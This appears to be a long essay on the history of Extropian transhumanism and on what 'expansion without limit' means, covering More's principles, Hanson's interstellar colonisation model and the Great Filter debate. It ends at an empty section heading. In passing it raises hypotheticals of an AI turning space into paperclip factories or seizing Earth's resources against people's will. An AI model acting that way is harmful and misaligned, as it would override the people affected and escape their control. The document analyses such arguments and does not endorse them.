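# Transhumanist expansionism and the assumption that advanced AI would want without limit

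## The Extropians and four meanings of expansion without limit

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. A transhumanist might hope, for example, to copy a human mind into a computer before the body fails, which is called uploading. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, as the anthropologist Abou Farman recounts in *Transhumanism* (2022), but the movement took shape only in the 1980s, in California. The Extropians were its optimistic, libertarian wing, and "boundless expansion" was one of their principles. Several people who argued on their mailing list in the 1990s later wrote founding texts on the risks of artificial intelligence, some of which predict that an advanced AI would seek resources without end. The prediction resembles the Extropian principle, but whether the two make the same claim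 depends on what "expansion without limit" means. The phrase can have at least four different meanings.

### The magazine, the institute and the list

The group began with *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More edited with a friend, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. More was a British philosophy student who had moved to Los Angeles and dropped the surname O'Connor. The first issue came out in the late summer of 1988 in just 50 copies, according to Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed*. Bell had coined the title as an opposite to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, among other things, and nothing in this definition implies that intelligence must spread. The Extropy Institute explained on its website that extropy was a metaphor for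 whatever helps people flourish, not a real force.

More and Bell went on to found the Extropy Institute, a small educational non-profit. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute: New Mission Statement and Information*, dated the founding to 1992, but Natasha Vita-More, the institute's last president, dated it to 1990 in the institute's *Next Steps* (2006). She also announced there that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute, with its mission "essentially completed". Before closing, the institute ran a series of conferences. At the first, in 1994, the computer scientist Hans Moravec spoke on how robots would supersede humans, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the keynote at the second, and the third drew 165 people.

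The institute was small. When McClellan (1995) profiled the Extropians for the *Observer* in *The Tomorrow People*, its office was upstairs in More's apartment. It had about 360 paid-up members, another 500 people followed its mailing list, and More admitted that it was just scraping by. McClellan thought the list, which had started in 1991, was the group's real meeting place. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, called the list perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, and added that some of the people on it were "not necessarily joiners".

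Four of the regulars matter most for what came later. Robin Hanson, an economist, was in McClellan's view "chief among the thinkers". Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who still signed some of his messages "Niklas", co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to give the movement a more academically respectable organization. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught American teenager. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) introduced himself to a stranger as a subscriber to the Extropians' list and told him that human history would end in less than thirty years.

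By 1998 all four were among the people Hanson had invited, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, to debate the idea that machines would soon outstrip human understanding. The debate ran on the Extropians' list that September, and the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) appear alongside two by Yudkowsky. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and made Sandberg one of his first hires. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on that institute (Ough, 2025), reports that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote together and that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the warning about AI to a wide public. Someone who later read the old messages for *A double feature on the extropians* was surprised by how much of the present debate on AI and existential risk the list had already covered in 1996.

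The personal link is real, but it doesn't show that everyone on the list shared the creed. In October 1997 Bostrom described extropianism as transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism. More objected that the Principles expressed attitudes and values and had never made libertarianism a defining idea. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, apologised and narrowed his definition to transhumanism plus the claim that More's Principles are right. He also asked More whether someone could be an extropian while believing that only a worldwide dictatorship would stop nanotechnology from ending life on earth. Under Bostrom's narrower definition, a transhumanist could post to the list for years without accepting boundless expansion as an ideal.

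### The vocabulary of the later arguments

A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, from science to political argument. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose idea the 1998 debate took up, had predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

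Writers on AI risk reason about what such a machine would do using a concept from economics called a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how strongly an agent prefers it. For someone's morning coffee, the rule might give 0 to no cup, 8 to one cup, and 10 to two or more. A person with this utility function has consistent preferences and no reason to drink a third cup. Another rule might add a point for every further cup, without limit. Both rules are utility functions, so saying that an agent has one, or maximises one, leaves open whether it will ever have enough.

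An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals only as means. In *Dark matter and ET*, a 2005 message to the list's successor, Hanson contrasted two imaginary civilisations that illustrate the difference. One settles new places only to run computations there, while the other's goal is to colonise as far and as fast as possible. An observer might not be able to tell them apart at an early stage, but the first has a reason to stop when it has computed what it wanted to know, and the second has none. Hanson advised expecting goals to vary widely.

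Finally, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the standard definition in nearly these terms. A plague that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could recover.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Intelligence expands without limit" can state an ideal, that it is good for minds to grow and spread and bad if they stop. It can also be a prediction about populations, that those who expand will come to outnumber or displace those who do not, whatever most of them want. It can be only a physical estimate, that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach vast quantities of matter and energy. Or it can be a claim about motive, that a particular agent will always want more. Ethics bears on the ideal, evolutionary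 theory and economics on the prediction, and physics and engineering on the estimate. The claim about motive needs evidence about the agent's psychology if it is a person, or its design and training if it is a machine.

The Extropians themselves separated these claims in the late summer of 1996. Hanson had circulated a draft paper on what he called the Great Filter. He argued that if dead matter easily gave rise to civilisations that spread between the stars, some of them should have arrived here by now, or at least visibly changed the sky, but none has. Some barrier must therefore stop almost everything on the path from dead matter to an expanding civilisation, and it may lie behind humanity or ahead of it.

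Bostrom (1996), in *Re: The great filter*, suggested on 13 August that advanced beings might prosper at home. They might see no reason to explore cold and monotonous space if virtual reality is richer, or to care about reality of any kind if drugs and electrical stimulation can bring satisfaction. He knew of no conclusive argument on the matter. Hanson (1996), in *The Great Filter*, replied the same day with an argument about motive, that even people lost in virtual worlds will want more and more hardware to run those worlds on. He also saw no reason why every member of an advanced society should lack interest in gaining more matter and energy, and thought it probably "only takes one" to set off the expansion.

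Sandberg (1996), in *Re: The great filter*, doubted that space colonisation was too hard, since people already knew in principle how to do it. But he thought a species' psychology would determine whether it got stuck in a virtual paradise, so humans might get stuck and, say, an intelligent hive might not. Another subscriber then protested that the Extropian principle of Boundless Expansion did not imply an explosion into space. Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: The Great Filter*, "I didn't mention Boundless Expansion." He argued from evolutionary pressure that if accessible resources exist, something will evolve to use them, which one can accept and still regret.

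The prediction that at least one civilisation will expand relies on there being many of them, so it can be almost certain even when any particular civilisation is very unlikely to expand. If each of 10,000 civilisations independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^10,000, which is more than 99.99 per cent.

Bostrom next objected to the assumption that societies stay varied. In a second message headed *Re: The Great Filter*, sent on 22 August, Bostrom (1996) wrote that new technology might make a social order more stable than any in history, and that some such orders would systematically suppress colonisation. He also doubted that present social science could be extended to minds with direct access to their own motivations. Two days later, Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: The Great Filter* that if even one civilisation in a thousand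 escaped such a fate, the empty sky would still need explaining, and that more ways for people to differ only make it more likely that someone sets out to colonise. This seems right as a reply about the empty sky, because that puzzle involves an enormous number of possible starting points. It does not address the case of one society that has locked itself in place, or of one machine with no rivals.

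It is also not always obvious what counts as one agent. That September a subscriber named Dan Clemmensen proposed that a superintelligence might use up its own star system and go no further, either because some breakthrough had ended its need for more computing power or because resources from other stars would take too long to yield a benefit. Hanson (1996), in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, treated the superintelligence as a collection of many components, some of which would go on wanting computation and some of which would value colonisation for its own sake. Sandberg (1996), in a reply under the same heading, gave a reason for this view, which was that signals take so long to cross a mind of that size that its parts would need a good deal of autonomy. The mind as a whole might decide that it had grown enough while its parts disagreed, much as a person can know that they have eaten enough and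 still feel hungry. If large minds work this way, a claim about competition applies inside what looked like a single agent, unless the mind can control its parts, in which case only its own motive matters.

The ideal came up again at one point in the discussion, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. In a later message headed *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) estimated that if the filter lies ahead, humanity has about one chance in 10^20 of ever starting a wave of colonisation. He called this "a truly terrifying prospect" for an extropian, and a reason to become obsessed with finding and avoiding disasters. The fear depends on valuing expansion, but it doesn't require believing that any human or machine wants without limit.

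### A contented civilisation

The physical estimate can be true while the other three claims are false. This would be so for an imaginary civilisation that lived on one planet but could easily reach the whole galaxy. None of its people would want more than they already had, and they would live under one stable order, with no rivals or breakaway groups. More settlements would only repeat lives that they already led, and the example assumes that such repetition adds nothing of value.

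Now suppose the stars are out of reach and only one other thing changes at a time. In the first case, families compete, and those who clear new land leave more descendants and crowd out those who stay put, even though each family wants only one farm and the crowding makes everyone worse off. The prediction is then true, although nobody is ambitious. In the second case, the old stable order remains, but one powerless citizen has a desire for land that no amount would satisfy. The claim about motive is then true of this citizen, but nothing else follows. In the third case, everyone is content, and further settlements would hold new and happy lives well worth having. Expansion would then be good, but it would not happen.

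Physicists and engineers can therefore settle the estimate without settling the other questions. *Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, starts from an earlier model in which a civilisation spends a small fraction of one solar system on self-copying probes and sends them to every reachable galaxy. The paper treats it as a separate question whether using up much of the available resources on such an expansion would be rational.

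Writers on AI risk have drawn on all four claims, often without saying when they switch from one to another. Bostrom's example of a machine that turns ever more of space into paperclip factories depends on the claim about motive, while the estimate of reachable resources only determines how far the machine could get. This leaves open how each claim entered the arguments about AI, and which of those arguments would fail if the claim were false.

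## Boundless expansion as a transhumanist ideal

"Boundless Expansion" was the first of the Extropian Principles for most of the 1990s, and Max More rewrote it several times. Harvey Newstrom, a list member, looked for old copies of the Principles and found none from before 1992. Hal Finney, another early member, found a 1991 message that did not yet include the principles on technology and self-organizing societies. More had a principle of "Cooperative Diversity" instead.

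### From Boundless Expansion to Perpetual Progress

In the August 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation later put on its website, More called for more intelligence, wisdom and "personal power", an unlimited lifespan, and the removal of natural, social, biological and psychological limits on what a person could become. He mentioned space only in the last sentence. The heading therefore covered both personal growth and expansion across the universe, and a reader could want the first without caring about the second.

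In the next version, from 1993, More replaced "personal power" with "effectiveness" and "infinite existence" with a call to advance without end, as a copy kept by the Christian Transhumanist Association shows. These changes removed power from the principle but made it more demanding, because a person could exist forever without advancing. More kept this summary in January 1996 and changed it again in 1998 and 2003.

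| Version | Name of the first principle | Lifespan sought | Closing words of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1992 | Boundless Expansion | unlimited | "Expansion into the universe and infinite existence" |
| January 1996 | Boundless Expansion | unlimited | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" |
| 1998 | Perpetual Progress | indefinite | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" |
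| 2003 | Perpetual Progress | open-ended | "Growing in healthy directions without bound" |

More renamed the principle of "Boundless Expansion" as part of a larger revision. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked the list in September 1998 to comment on a draft that enlarged the Principles from five to seven, and explained that he wanted a more sober tone. Members had remembered the old five by their initials, BEST DO IT SO. One complained to More that BIST DO IT SO SORT did not have the same ring, so the first principle in the draft was probably "Boundless Improvement". In the final text it was "Perpetual Progress". The sentence about expanding into the universe did not change with the name, and More removed it from the summary only in 2003.

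More (2000) explained the name change to the list in June of that year, saying that a number of people had disliked "Boundless Expansion" because it gave the impression "that we wanted to 'pave over the universe'". He still thought that "expansion" conveyed the many possible directions of progress better than the word "progress" did, and asked how to keep it without its imperialist overtones. Sandberg answered that he preferred the old name too. He agreed that people too easily ascribed the paving idea to Extropians, but did not see this as a reason to abandon a good term.

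More's explanation is probably true but incomplete. He had been thinking of a new name since August 1996, when a subscriber named Eric Watt Forste pointed out that critics liked to turn "boundless" into a supposed principle of "boundless optimism". More called this an excellent point and leaned towards "limitless improvement". Some members thought the later wording too tame. One, who had been chanting the 1993 principles for years, complained in *v2.5 vs v3.0* that the new version's "practical optimism" "is not going to get us into space".

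Other changes drew less comment but matter more. In January 1996 More had defined extropy as a measure of, among other things, energy and growth. Extropians sought to increase extropy, so on this definition a civilisation that used more energy was to that extent a better one. More (1998), *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, drops both words from the definition. The move into space also became less certain. In 1996 the future "will bring" it, in 1998 Extropians "expect" it, and in More (2003), *Principles of Extropy*, it is only "likely". More still wrote in 2003 that migration into space would enormously enlarge the available energy and resources. But he no longer answered people who say that enough is enough with "Forward! Upward! Outward!", and instead suggested trying again with a fresh approach.

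### The case for never stopping

The 1996 text contains the fullest reasoning for the principle under its old name. More began with resources, whose limits he called "not immutable". When a material runs short, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it, find substitutes and invent ways of doing without it. If copper becomes expensive enough, for example, telephone companies will lay glass fibre instead. The economist Julian Simon had made this case at length in *The Ultimate Resource*, whose title refers to human ingenuity. More included the book among the ten he recommended first.

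This is a good argument against predictions that a particular material is about to run out, but it does not show that growth can go on forever. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach about 10^43 times today's level after 5,000 years. Even at the speed of light, people could by then have reached at most a few billion stars, which together emit less than 10^24 times the energy humanity uses now. Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* gave the Extropians their picture of machines that build things atom by atom, was also among the first ten on More's reading list, and he devoted a chapter to the limits to growth. Readers of the list therefore had a reason to treat "boundless" as a direction rather than a forecast.

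More also wrote that people should think well of themselves but never be satisfied, because "a probing mind can always envisage a superior self in the future". That is probably true, but it doesn't follow that the superior self is worth the effort. A violinist of sixty can imagine playing better and still decide that it isn't worth four more hours of practice a day. More's conclusion holds only if improvement is always worth the effort, and he presented this as a choice of character, of "challenge over comfort", without arguing for it. That is a reasonable way to state an ideal, but it gives no reason to expect that other minds will share it.

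Endless self-improvement also doesn't have to use up endless matter. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom More quoted near the top of the Principles, had argued that life in a cooling universe could go on thinking forever with a finite store of energy if it ran ever colder and slower and hibernated for longer and longer stretches. Dyson repeated the argument in *Infinite in All Directions*, which was further down the reading list. Later physicists have doubted that the scheme would work in a universe whose expansion is speeding up, as ours seems to be. If it did work, someone who wanted to live and learn forever would need only a finite amount of energy.

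Finally, More appealed to evolution. In his telling, mindless matter gave rise to simple chemical reactions, then to instinct, then to conscious learning, and progress sped up at each stage. Extropians wished to "sustain and quicken" this process by taking charge of it. Hans Moravec told a similar story in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described how human minds might move into machines and welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's descendants. More reviewed the book in the second issue of *Extropy*, and Moravec later wrote two articles for the magazine, according to the index in Reboil's *Extropy*. Moravec was content for the robots to replace their makers, but More did not adopt this view and expected people to merge with their technology and advance with it.

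The appeal to evolution is weak because natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, including parasites such as tapeworms. More recognised this in 1996 when, looking for a new name, he rejected "boundless evolution" because he agreed with Forste that "evolution" is a value-neutral term. If the process is neutral, the fact that it once produced intelligence is no reason to continue it. The reason has to be that intelligence is good, which restates the ideal without arguing for it. Bostrom later drew nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. According to *Cosmos-Politanism*, by Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier (2024), he held that undirected evolution was immoral because of the enormous suffering it caused.

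In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler argued that life must spread through the entire universe and steer its eventual collapse. In the last moments before the end, which he called the Omega Point, life would have unlimited energy for computation, enough to bring back everyone who had ever lived. On this account, a civilisation that stopped expanding halfway would never reach the Omega Point.

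Tipler's influence on the Principles is harder to establish than Moravec's. More left him off the 1996 reading list, though the *Observer* profile of 1995 mentions "the physics of immortality" among the subjects that the Extropians' magazine covered. The two men also disagreed outright about a final endpoint, which was the subject of Tipler's whole theory. When a subscriber took "Perpetual Progress" to mean a straight line from the present to a glorious posthuman future, More replied that it meant continual improvement and "*not* the reaching of some final endpoint".

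### Free individuals and no central plan

The ideal of unlimited progress is much older than the Extropians, and not everyone who held it was a libertarian. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century philosopher, asking whether it would be absurd to think the human race "capable of unlimited progress". In the 1920s two left-wing British scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, imagined such progress continuing in space. Bell and Taillandier describe how Haldane imagined humanity's descendants on Venus, 40 million years from now, as a telepathic "super-organism with no possible limits to its progress", whose members did not regard the individual as an end in itself. Bernal, a Marxist, wanted permanent colonies in hollowed-out asteroids and expected human brains eventually to join into near-immortal group minds.

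More also wanted to settle the stars, but for the opposite reason. In 1991, as Bell and Taillandier report, he wrote that Earth would probably remain "statist", but that a civilisation spread across the planets and later the stars would make a far better "framework for utopia". The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick had used that phrase for a society in which people are free to form and leave communities of many kinds. On this view, space was somewhere to go if you disliked your government. Tom Bell, More's co-editor, thought the wait for space settlements might be long and proposed settling the open sea in the meantime, calling it "the last free place on Earth". If an ocean platform can substitute for a planet, at least part of the point of expanding was to get away. That wish can be satisfied, because once everyone who wants to leave has somewhere to live, more territory adds nothing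 to their freedom.

The Principles also limited how anyone might expand. In 1996 More wrote that "We seek neither to rule others nor to be ruled", and he rejected coercion even for "the good of the whole". While revising the text in 1998, he told the list that he wanted it to be "abundantly obvious" that Extropians did not pursue their goals through coercion or control by experts. Two years later a subscriber named Emlyn proposed replacing "progress" with "self-actualization". More refused because a person might actualize a viciously destructive or parasitic self, which would not be extropic.

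A machine that seized the Earth's resources against its inhabitants' will would therefore violate the Extropian ideal. More hardly discussed such machines in the Principles. In 1996 he listed artificial intelligence among a dozen or so technologies that would speed up change, and looked forward to people merging with the products of their minds. He did not predict what an AI would want, and Hanson based his prediction about colonisation on competition rather than on the Extropian ideal.

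More's conditions did not cover uninhabited solar systems, however, because a rule against coercion protects only people and their property. He set no limit on how much of such a system a peaceful person might claim or what they might do with it. Mike Lorrey, who took part in the discussion of June 2000, thought that Robert Bradbury's proposals to dismantle whole solar systems were "probably the epitome" of paving over the universe. Lorrey liked many of Bradbury's ideas and put most of the blame on the public, which he thought associated expansion with urban sprawl. But he preferred to speak of turning the universe into gardens and parks, and said that this was closer to what many Extropians wanted. The readers who had objected to "Boundless Expansion" were right that nothing in it forbade paving a place where nobody lived, though it did not demand paving either.

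### Three pictures of the posthuman future

The Extropians were only one wing of transhumanism, and others in the movement could value expansion for quite different reasons. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She identified three conceptions of the posthuman future and three corresponding liberal ideas of what moves history. The Promethean conception corresponds to the unlimited liberty of an individual remade by technology, the spontaneous to the market's power to organize knowledge, and the scalar to the rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term. Expansion plays a different role in each pair.

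In a Promethean future, people expand by overcoming their own limits, the most important of which is death. Distance is just another limit, so a woman who had conquered ageing and tripled her intelligence would count as a success even if she never left her home town. In a spontaneous future, growth results from many people acting for their own reasons, without anyone having to aim at the total, just as a city grows even though most of its residents only wanted a flat near work. More's Principles combine both pictures. Self-transformation and unlimited lifespans belong to the first, and the price system belongs to the second.

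Size matters for its own sake only in the scalar future. If interests simply add up, a future with twice as many equally good lives is twice as good, and adding another good life always improves it. Bell and Taillandier trace this kind of reasoning to Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues, who drew on population ethics to argue that people today have special obligations to bring about descendants with the highest moral capacity, whether biological or digital. Of the three futures, this one comes closest to a demand without limit and is furthest from More's individualism. But the demand is for good lives, whoever lives them, so it would give an agent no reason to accumulate resources that no one would use well.

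The prospect of a vast future also gives people who want it a reason to be careful now. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier describes both utopian visions of posthumanity and visions that centre on reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation last. Someone who held the second kind of view might well delay expansion for a thousand years if that made disaster less likely. An Extropian in 1992 who hoped to travel to the stars personally would find that delay harder to accept.

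### Transhumanists who did not want to expand

Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, had little interest in space. He thought journeys to other planets were possible only in the remote future, a scepticism that Bell and Taillandier call unusual for a transhumanist. He also hoped that humanity would become spiritually one, and he believed that the roundness of the Earth helped, because people who cannot spread out indefinitely have to come to terms with each other. He thought an unbounded cosmos would dilute that unity. He even thought there were insurmountable biological barriers to what human beings could achieve. He still wanted them to go beyond their present condition through education, birth control and eugenics, but to do so on Earth.

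In June 2000, in a thread that began with voluntary simplicity, Emlyn objected to the idea of progress itself. Emlyn agreed with all the Principles except the first, which "reeks of modernism", and thought it added little to the other six. Emlyn argued that people could improve themselves, use technology intelligently and defend an open society without committing to advance forever. More admitted that the principles overlapped, but he kept the first because he saw it as a "metaprinciple" from which some of the others could be derived. He said that he was collecting notes for a version 4.0 and that some rearrangement was likely. The 2003 version, which no longer had the sentence about expanding into the universe, was numbered 3.11. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes it as still current.

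## Expansion as the predicted result of competition

Unlike the Extropian ideal, Hanson's prediction about colonisation does not depend on anyone approving of expansion, because he expects those who spread fastest to end up with most of the territory. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the rise of farming as a plausible historical case. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support more people, and they tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread this way over thousands of years, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if they could.

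For example, suppose a patient lineage and a hasty one start with one colony each, and their colonies increase by 10 and 20 per cent per generation respectively. After 50 generations the hasty lineage has 98.7 per cent of all colonies, and after 100 it has 99.98 per cent. Even if it had started with one colony in a thousand, it would have half of them after about 80 generations. This can happen without anyone in the hasty lineage wanting a majority. Its members may simply leave home early because they dislike crowds.

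The patient lineage has not shrunk, however, and after 100 generations it has nearly 14,000 colonies. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) points out that being "outcompeted" can mean either losing resources until one dies out or surviving with an ever smaller share of the total. While there is empty space, the patient lineage only loses share. Once the space is full, its survival depends on whether it can defend what it has, and Bostrom thought it questionable whether such a group could do so forever.

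### Hanson's model of the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) analyzed how this kind of competition would affect interstellar colonization. Hanson credited the idea to Carl Feynman, who suggested that a selection effect might determine how colonists at the frontier behave. A selection effect is a pattern that arises because some types outlast or outgrow others, regardless of what most of them want.

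In the model, colonists launch craft called "seeds" towards "oases", which are places such as stars where matter and energy are plentiful. A seed that lands at an empty oasis grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce property rights in empty star systems against craft travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that all colonists had the same technology and that it had stopped changing.

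The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver safely to the next region is

G = R/(C·A)

where R is the resources that the colony has built up by launch time, after paying for its launching equipment, C is the cost of each additional seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one, on average, to survive the journey. A colony with a million units of resources and a cost of 100 units per seed can launch 10,000 seeds. If one seed in 5,000 survives, then A is 5,000 and G is 2.

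Colonists can trade some of this growth for speed by launching sooner, which makes R smaller, or by aiming farther, which makes A larger. If each generation covers a distance x and takes time T from landing to landing, the lineage's average speed is x/T. Hanson's rule is that the colonists at the leading edge will be those who maximize x/T while keeping G at 1 or more, since a lineage with G below 1 dies out. If G is 2, some colonists can leave a little earlier and still replace themselves, and their descendants will pull ahead of everyone else's. This continues until no spare growth is left, so at a stable frontier G is exactly 1, meaning that on average only one of the 10,000 seeds founds a new colony.

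Small differences in how long colonists wait before launching add up to large differences in distance. Suppose that all seeds fly ten light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. Colonists who grow for 100 years before they launch advance ten light years every 120 years, while those who grow for 60 years do so every 80. After 12,000 years, the slower group is 1,000 light years from home and the faster group 1,500, provided that both can replace themselves.

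Because so many seeds are lost on the way, tougher ones are far more valuable. If every kilometre is equally dangerous, A rises exponentially with distance, and a seed that is twice as hard to destroy needs only the square root of the original number of launches. If one plain seed in a trillion would survive, one in a million would survive with twice the toughness, and one in a thousand with four times the toughness. Hanson concluded that a trillion plain seeds are worth a million seeds twice as tough. A frontier colony would therefore pay up to a million times as much for each tougher seed.

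Although this expansion is limitless, the colonists would leave a great deal behind. Hanson compared them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but hardly touches the slow-burning trunks. Enclosing a star to catch its light, for example, might take too long to be worthwhile, and colonists who had fallen behind would hurry to catch up instead of settling down. The model therefore predicts that some colonists will keep moving outwards, but not that anyone will use up everything within reach.

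The model predicts colonists' motives rather than assuming them. Hanson expected that, after enough generations, colonists at the frontier would value mainly whatever kept them there. In his 1996 exchange with Clemmensen about superintelligences that stay at home, he had already argued that competition also shapes patience, and that agents would come to care about the more distant future as growth reaches its limits. These predictions are about the survivors of long competition, and they give little information about what the first colonists, or the first superintelligence, would want.

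### Objections on the Extropians' list

Hanson announced the paper on the list on 17 March 1998, and subscribers soon questioned its assumptions. One suggested that colonists with common ancestors might respect each other's property, so that violations would occur only where unrelated groups met. Hanson replied that each region would still fear falling behind its neighbours. In a message headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked whether this pressure would apply only at the borders, so that each region might concentrate its resources there and leave its interior almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

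Hanson also thought a wave of colonists might already have passed by here without staying long enough to build anything visible. Eugene Leitl accepted this for the pioneers but expected mutations to turn some of their descendants into "squatters", who would stay and rebuild whole star systems, producing visible effects within about a thousand years. Hanson found this plausible and admitted he had not modelled it, though he wondered how much the machines would mutate. If Leitl was right, Hanson's explanation of the quiet sky fails, but the case for expansion gets stronger, because squatters would use the resources the pioneers had left.

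Hanson says in the July version of the paper that its most serious omission may be slower waves of colonists with different preferences. He estimates that a second wave from the same starting point, moving at 79 per cent of the speed of the first, would have reached about half the volume. The fastest colonists would therefore hold the frontier, but even quite slow ones could end up with a large part of the settled universe behind it.

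### What would stop the race

Hanson's argument depends on several conditions. Colonists must differ in how they expand, and their descendants must inherit the difference, since a fast-expanding lineage will lose its lead if its descendants prefer to settle down. The argument also requires that nobody can enforce rules at the frontier, and that the race lasts long enough for small advantages to add up before the colonists meet another civilisation or run out of room. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later essay by Hanson, gives at least a 5 per cent chance that a similar set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. That is enough to take the model seriously, but it is far from a forecast that expansion is inevitable.

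A singleton, a single human or machine decision-maker that no rival can oppose, could remove several of these conditions at once. Hanson imagined a strong central government that kept all colonists close to one standard personality for a million years, with each colonist preventing deviations in neighbours and descendants. If they all wanted to colonise slowly, colonisation would be slow. If the singleton wanted to expand, its expansion would depend only on its own motive, because it would have no competitors.

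Such a government would have to act before colonists get too far away to catch. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, richer and better-equipped pursuers can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth and innovation slow, pursuers lose this advantage and cannot catch colonists who have a long enough lead, because no ship or weapon can travel faster than light. Hanson's crucial period therefore begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible and ends when a sufficiently varied group has escaped.

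Assadi adds two possible remedies besides world government: strong agreements between many powers, and defences so good that a community can safely ignore its rivals. If competition would decide the future without any of these three, the chance that it will do so is at least the chance that all three are missing. For example, if the first has an even chance of being missing, and each of the others has an even chance given that those before it are missing, the chance that all three are missing is one in eight.

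Assadi also suggests that advanced AI could make it easier to keep a civilisation's values fixed, because computers can correct copying errors and people could reset a system whose goals had drifted. Accurate copying would slow the kind of mutation that Leitl expected, but it would preserve the habits of hasty and patient lineages alike, so it would not stop the race if the colonists already differed when they left.

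### Civilisations that prefer to stay small

Some astronomers have used selection to reach the opposite conclusion. In a 1983 passage that Hanson quotes, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations do not last long once they have weapons that can destroy them. Almost every individual in the surviving civilisations would have learned to live in mutual respect, so the societies that lasted long enough to colonise the galaxy would be those least inclined to build empires. Michael Papagiannis argued a year later that the distances between stars would limit every civilisation's growth, and that only those that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive the resulting crisis.

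Sagan and Newman give a reason to expect few conquerors, but people can settle an empty star system without attacking anyone. Papagiannis's argument works only if the stars are out of reach, because otherwise people can escape the crisis by leaving, without changing their goals. Both arguments also require very uniform behavior. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other astronomers call this kind of assumption the "monocultural fallacy".

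The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković has made a fuller case for staying small. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays mainly in its home system and tries to use its resources more efficiently. He argues that beyond a certain size a civilisation loses efficiency because its signals take longer and pick up more noise. A city-state would not have to leave when its sun ran out of fuel, because it could draw energy from the dead star's gravitational field. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into potentially usable energy, and the gravitational field offers at least ten times as much. A city-state would also waste so little light and heat that it would be hard to see from a distance.

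Ćirković thinks transhumanists are inconsistent about motives. They explain human expansion by drives that evolved through natural selection and expect technology to free people from their biology, yet they assume those drives will remain. This is a good objection to anyone who infers posthumans' desires from those of humans today. It does not refute Hanson, because his colonists don't need biological drives as long as they differ from one another and pass those differences on to their successors. Minds in computers might do this better than animals do, because they can copy themselves using few resources.

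Ćirković has a better answer to *Burning the Cosmic Commons* itself. He calls Hanson's scenario "almost a *reductio ad absurdum* for expansionism" and argues that, since people can already foresee such a ruinous race, advanced societies will probably commit themselves early to another path. He adds that efficient city-states might contain any neighbours who tried to build empires. Such early coordination would work only if it bound everyone able to leave, because even a small unbound minority would still set the pace of expansion at the frontier.

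Expansion can also stall without any such policy. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) reports simulations in which a civilisation could fill the galaxy only if each inhabited planet sent colonies to more than about three others. With fewer, civilisations died out or stopped after taking a small part of the galaxy. This threshold is higher than Hanson's because he counts only seeds that survive, whereas some colonies in the simulations kept dying on unsuitable planets. If founding a colony takes a lot of resources, a civilisation could easily fall below the threshold. But if its settlements founded different numbers of colonies, the most prolific might still exceed it.

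### The Great Filter and the empty sky

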